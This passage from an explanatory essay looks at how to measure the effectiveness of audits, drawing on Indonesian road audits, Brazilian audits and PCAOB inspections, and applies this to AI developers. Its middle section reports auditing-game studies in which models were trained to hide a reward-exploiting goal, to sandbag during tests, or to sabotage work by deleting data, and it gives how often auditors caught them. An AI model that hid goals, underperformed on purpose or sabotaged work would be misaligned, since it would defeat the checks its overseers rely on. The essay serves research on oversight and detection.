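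Charities and trade unions have often demanded environmental and social audits, and companies have often resisted them, which suggests that audits do more than provide comfort. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome results. Maltby cites an Ernst & Young audit that disclosed lethal dangers to Nike workers in Vietnam in 1997.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to critics with a model of how the audit trail, the records that let an auditor retrace what happened, shapes an organisation over time. The model may explain how auditing changes organisations, but it does not show that all audits are rituals. Auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully once their incentives changed. Power's account fits some audits well, particularly those that check only whether a company has procedures, but Maltby is right that others uncover real dangers, and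 a count of audits includes both kinds.

### Why the number of findings is ambiguous too

Counting the problems that auditors report, instead of the audits, can also mislead because auditors raise false alarms. Suppose the audits in both Regime A and Regime B wrongly fail 5 per cent of sound systems. Regime A's auditors would then report about 32 problems, of which only 10 are real, while Regime B's would report 25, of which 24 are real. Regime A would still look better if judged by the number of findings.

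Changes over time in the number of reported problems are just as hard to interpret. If a company's auditors report 40 problems one year and 10 the next, the company may have fixed most of them, hired a more lenient firm, or narrowed the scope of the audit. An increase could mean that the company has become careless or that it has hired a better auditor.

Findings also differ greatly in importance. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied government audits of village road projects in Indonesia. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. In half the villages, officials had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, and in 17 per cent they lacked enough receipts. When auditors found no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, someone might have stolen the money or just lost the receipt.

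These procedural findings were still somewhat informative. When engineers independently estimated how much money was missing, they found less missing in villages that the auditors had rated higher for administration. The auditors' ratings of the road's physical quality did not predict how much was missing. An outsider who knew only the number of findings could not have known which kind was informative.

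### Whether frequent audits deter misconduct

Frequent audits may prevent harm even when they find nothing, because people behave better when they expect an auditor. There is good evidence for this effect, which the formula for problems fixed leaves out.

Olken ran an experiment in 608 villages that were about to build a road. A project normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. Once the roads were built, Olken's engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much material the builders had used, and his survey team checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported spending.

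Making an audit certain reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, although almost 20 per cent was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors seldom found proof of a crime, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. But the auditors read their results aloud at an open village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public disgrace. The effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that audits there reduced the missing share to about 6 per cent.

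An experiment in Brazil had a similar result. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that raising local governments' annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points cut the share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement by about 10 points, but found no evidence that it affected the quality of basic health care. Publicity seems to have helped in Brazil as well. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* found that audits also affected corruption in neighbouring municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about the results.

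Whether weak audits deter an AI company depends partly on how much it would lose if caught. Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping some safety tests, and a yearly audit has a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If being caught would cost the developer $20 million in fines and lost customers, the expected loss is $4 million, which is more than it saves. If being caught would cost only $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois, the developer gains by skipping the tests even if the auditor is certain to find out.

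More frequent audits raise the risk of discovery if each one gives the auditor a new chance to find the problem. If each of five independent audits has a 20 per cent chance of revealing that a developer skipped certain tests, the chance that at least one will reveal it is 67 per cent. But if the developer knows that none of the auditors checks for those tests, five audits are no more likely than one to deter it from skipping them.

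Deterrence also works only on things that people choose to do, such as an official stealing cement or a developer skipping a test. A developer cannot choose to remove a backdoor it does not know about, although the prospect of an audit might make the developer search harder.

Audits can also push misconduct into places that auditors do not examine. The Indonesian auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but not who got jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay. Olken thinks officials may have replaced theft with nepotism, but he calls the evidence suggestive, since officials may have hired relatives they trusted to work well. If auditors examined only the models that an AI developer sells, the developer could similarly move its riskiest work to models that only its own staff use.

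Extra visits probably deterred more misconduct in Indonesia than in Gujarat because the Indonesian villages went from almost no chance of an audit to certainty, and because the results were public. In Gujarat, the regulator already visited the worst plants often and largely reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so most other plants had little to fear from another inspection. Frontier developers are closer to the Indonesian villages in that most have never faced a compulsory audit of their safety practices. The first such audits may therefore change their behaviour more than later ones, provided the public can read the results.

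## How to measure whether audits work

A regulator can measure each step between an audit and a repaired flaw, but this takes more work than counting reports. The hardest part is finding out what auditors missed.

### Coverage weighted by risk

Ordinary coverage treats a shop's chatbot and a hospital's triage program as equally important. A regulator can correct this by giving each system a weight, such as the number of people it affects multiplied by the harm a mistake could do:

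risk-weighted coverage = total weight of audited systems ÷ total weight of all systems in scope

Suppose 90 shop chatbots have a risk weight of 1 each and 10 triage programs have a risk weight of 50 each. If auditors examine only the chatbots, ordinary coverage is 90 per cent, but risk-weighted coverage is 15 per cent. If they examine only the triage programs, ordinary coverage is 10 per cent and risk-weighted coverage is 85 per cent.

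The regulator needs a list of all the systems in scope, which New York City never had for its hiring tools. It also has to set the weights, and companies have a reason to seek lower ones for their own systems. For example, a hospital supplier might register its triage program as "administrative support". The regulator should therefore publish the weights before the audits begin and check a sample of the companies' descriptions of their systems. Even then, this measure shows only that auditors examined the right systems, not that they found anything.

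### Hiding a flaw and seeing who finds it

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting known errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

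All four teams were looking for one flaw in one model, so three successes out of four do not establish a general detection rate of 75 per cent. The exercise is also hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. The agents that Anthropic tested on it in July 2025 won less than half the time, even when they combined their findings.

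Auditors did much worse when the people preparing the models tried harder to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and another team investigated them. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, but the first team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

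The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

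Retraining on a single worked example of the right answer made both sandbagging models show their full ability. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors could not use it to tell which models were sandbagging. Developers can apparently remove this kind of flaw more reliably than auditors can detect it. Taylor and colleagues warn that with so few models and only one team of auditors, they could not estimate a detection rate.

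Auditors find flaws more easily when nobody has tried to hide them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then spent up to two hours on the results and classified all five models correctly.

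The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. A regulator that read only the scores could have cleared two models that were deleting data or breaking code.

### How much the result depends on the flaw

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The agent could make ten guesses, which made success easier, but it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, which made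 success harder.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. A regulator could therefore more than double its auditors' apparent detection rate by planting easier flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which group most resembles future frontier models.

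A planted flaw may also fail to appear in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in over half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. If an auditor found the flaw in all seven and in none of the other six, the measured detection rate would be 54 per cent, even though the auditor had missed almost nothing. Anyone who plants a flaw should therefore confirm that the model shows it before testing auditors. The check does not overturn AuditBench's main results, which come from versions built on a larger model.

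The highest detection rate comes from audits of much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts (96 per cent), although it could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

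It also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, and about 15 per cent of the 1,089 did not appear in the model at all. On models with no planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts. Its instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, which a real auditor rarely knows in advance, and a simple script written for those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

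A detection rate should be reported with the kinds of flaw involved, the access the auditors had, and how often they failed a sound system. If false alarms weren't counted, an auditor could score 100 per cent by failing every system.

Auditors can also prepare for the flaws they expect, or work harder when they know they are being tested. The regulator should therefore plant new kinds of flaw each year and include the flawed models in ordinary audits without warning, which requires a developer to help and keep the test secret. The regulator also needs to plant many flaws, because an auditor who finds 8 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent.

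### Agreement and repeated audits

A cheaper test is to give two auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions, which shows whether a conclusion depends on who the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors among the measures of audit quality they would like to see published.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because auditors who pass nearly everyone will usually agree by accident. If two auditors each pass 90 of 100 systems at random, they will agree on about 82 of them (81 that both pass and 1 that both fail). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

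kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two auditors agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 91 of 100 systems and chance alone would produce agreement on 82, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Auditors can raise kappa by comparing notes or following the same template. They can also agree and both be wrong if they share a blind spot.

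Re-performance goes further than reading the first auditor's file, because the second auditor gathers the evidence again. In Gujarat, engineers repeated pollution readings and exposed auditors who had invented numbers. To repeat an AI audit, the second auditor needs the same access as the first and a stored copy of the version the first one examined. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to record their procedures in enough detail for someone else to repeat them and, where possible, to set their questions and pass marks before they see any results.

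The regulator should choose at random which audits to repeat, after the first auditor has reported. If auditors know in advance which audits will be repeated, they can do those carefully and rush the others. The second auditor should not see the first auditor's conclusion, because they may be tempted to confirm it. When two careful auditors still disagree, someone has to find out why before blaming either, because the criteria may be vague.

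### Whether companies fix what auditors find

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini checked whether a public audit had led companies to improve their products. The audit, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of gender classifiers, had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test on newer versions of the companies' classifiers. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35 to 17 per cent at IBM, from 21 to under 2 per cent at Microsoft, and from about 35 to 4 per cent at Face++.

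They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 31 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos. This suggests that publicity made a difference, but nobody had measured those two companies earlier, so they might have been improving too. The three named companies also knew which test they had done badly on and could have tuned their software to it. An auditor checking whether a problem has been fixed should therefore use new examples.

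More recently, METR's 2025 review led Anthropic to revise parts of its sabotage report, but the revisions fixed problems in the company's argument without changing the model.

To calculate a remediation rate, a regulator needs a dated list of serious findings and evidence that someone retested each repair. Repair time is also useful, but an average that covers only completed repairs can be very misleading. If a company fixes 4 of 10 problems within ten days and leaves the other 6 open for a year, that average is ten days or less. The share fixed within 90 days, 40 per cent here, accounts for the open problems. Companies can still improve their figures by splitting an easy problem into five or by persuading the auditor to classify a hard one as minor.

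### Serious incidents at systems that passed

Audits exist to prevent harm, so a regulator should also count serious incidents involving systems that had recently passed an audit. To match incidents to audits, officials need a duty to report incidents and a register of audits. They should note whether the audit covered the problem and whether the company had changed the system since. If engineers removed a chatbot's filter after the audit and it then gave dangerous medical advice, the auditor may have done nothing wrong.

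Audited systems may have fewer incidents than unaudited ones for reasons other than the audits. Suppose 100 audited systems have 3 serious incidents in a year and 100 unaudited ones have 12. The audits may have prevented some incidents, or the companies that buy audits may be more cautious to begin with. Choosing at random which systems are audited first would help to separate the two explanations.

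The worst incidents are too rare to count usefully. Even if ten frontier developers each had a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that none of them had one in three years. Near misses are more common and so more informative, but a company can reduce the reported number by not disclosing them, and a rise may mean only that its staff have become more honest about reporting them.

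### How American inspectors check financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It inspects a firm every year if the firm has at least 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise.

Inspectors look at a small selection of each firm's audits. For the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), they chose 64: 48 because of their risk, 12 at random, and 4 for a team that studies current topics. They then reviewed part of each audit, usually a difficult part. The most quoted finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence for it. At one client, for example, Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, though the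 client's accounts may still have been correct.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
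| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Other reported rates are higher. Inspectors found problems in 39 per cent of all the audits they inspected in 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025) and in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

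### Why the deficiency rate does not describe all audits

The PCAOB warns that the audits it selects for inspection are not a representative sample. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky. If 30 per cent of the risky audits and 5 per cent of the others are deficient, the firm's overall deficiency rate is 10 per cent. Inspectors who pick 48 risky audits and another 12 at random from all 1,000 would expect to find about 16 deficient ones, a rate of 26 per cent. If they picked 12 risky audits and 48 at random the next year, the expected rate would fall to 14 per cent, even though the firm's work had not changed.

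The random audits alone would give a fair estimate of how often audits are deficient, but there are very few of them. In 2024 and 2025, inspectors found no deficient audits among the 24 Deloitte audits they picked at random. All the deficient ones came from the group picked for risk. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 12 per cent. The measured rate could also be too low, because inspectors read only part of each audit.

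The sharp fall in 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a Big Four rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and puts the odds that luck explains the fall from 20 to 8 per cent at 1 in 14,000. Another possible explanation is that the board dropped some draft findings, which firms can contest in private. The post suggests this but calls it speculation.

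The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate removed the measure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026). Its disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

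CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on how firms control the quality of their work instead of on what he calls a "non-statistical sample of audits". His criticism of the sample is fair, but good procedures do not guarantee good audits, and inspectors who read fewer audits would find it harder to notice bad ones. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality control.

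One PCAOB practice would be easy to copy. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In March 2026 it released more of one earlier report because the firm had not dealt with the criticisms in time (PCAOB, 2026). The practice gives firms a deadline and a strong incentive to meet it, though clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing about its weaknesses.

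### An auditor of auditors for AI

The non-profit that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would be a similar "auditor of auditors". It could pay more than a government agency and adapt faster, but a government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, and could fine them or refer serious cases for prosecution or other enforcement. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

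That last power would make it stronger than the PCAOB in one respect. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's file and the client's public statements but have no direct access to the client's managers or records, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. Similarly, an AI inspector who could read only the auditor's file could not find a backdoor that the auditor had missed.

Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues propose that independent groups check whether audit reports give enough detail for others to repeat the work and include the disclosures required by AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators. They also propose a live public tracker of each developer's safety policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and its latest audit conclusions. Readers could then see whether a company had replaced its auditor after a critical report, or whether its last audit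 predated its newest model. The tracker should also show the scope of each audit, because otherwise a review of office procedures would look as thorough as a year-long investigation.

The body could cost far less than the PCAOB. Repeating a tenth of the 90 release audits a year in the earlier example, at 24 person-weeks each, would take between five and six full-time auditors, or about $1.9 million a year at $350,000 per auditor. The harder problem is that those auditors would otherwise be doing first audits. Repeating audits is still worth it, because without any checks nobody would know whether the other 81 were any good.

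Capture is a more serious objection. AI has few experts, and many of them have worked for the companies or auditors that the body would oversee. Brundage and colleagues would therefore reserve a significant share of the board for people from outside both industries. The PCAOB has the same problem. Its chairman, Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* (2026). That background helps him understand inspections, and there is no public evidence that he favoured the firm, but investors may reasonably wonder whether he did after EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent.

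Governments can also capture an inspector by replacing its board or cutting its budget. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding the inspector from varied sources and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. This would protect the inspector from any one government, but rival governments might block each other's candidates, and few would welcome foreign appointees overseeing audits of systems their armed forces use.

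Auditors are scarce, and overlapping jurisdictions could waste their time. Illinois requires audits, California will designate auditors, and the European Commission has its own powers over the same developers, so an auditor might have to prepare three sets of records about one model. Brundage and colleagues would let requirements vary between jurisdictions but aim for standards that many governments endorse. Regulators could start by accepting the same evidence and drawing their own conclusions from it, which would not require them to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

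### What to publish beside the audit count

A regulator could publish a few figures each year along with the number of audits. The values here are invented:

| Figure | Example | What readers also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted coverage | 42% | How the regulator set the weights |
| Planted flaws found | 14 of 40, with false alarms on 3 of 20 sound systems | The kinds of flaw and the auditors' access |
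| Repeated audits that reached the same conclusion | 9 of 12 | How the regulator chose them, and what the disagreements were about |
| Serious problems fixed within 90 days | 22 of 30 | Who retested the repairs |
| Serious incidents at systems that had passed | 4 in 300 system-years | The rate at comparable systems without an audit |

If a regulator can start with only one of these methods, it should repeat a random sample of audits. This doesn't require specially built models or years of incident data, and every auditor would know that someone might check their work.
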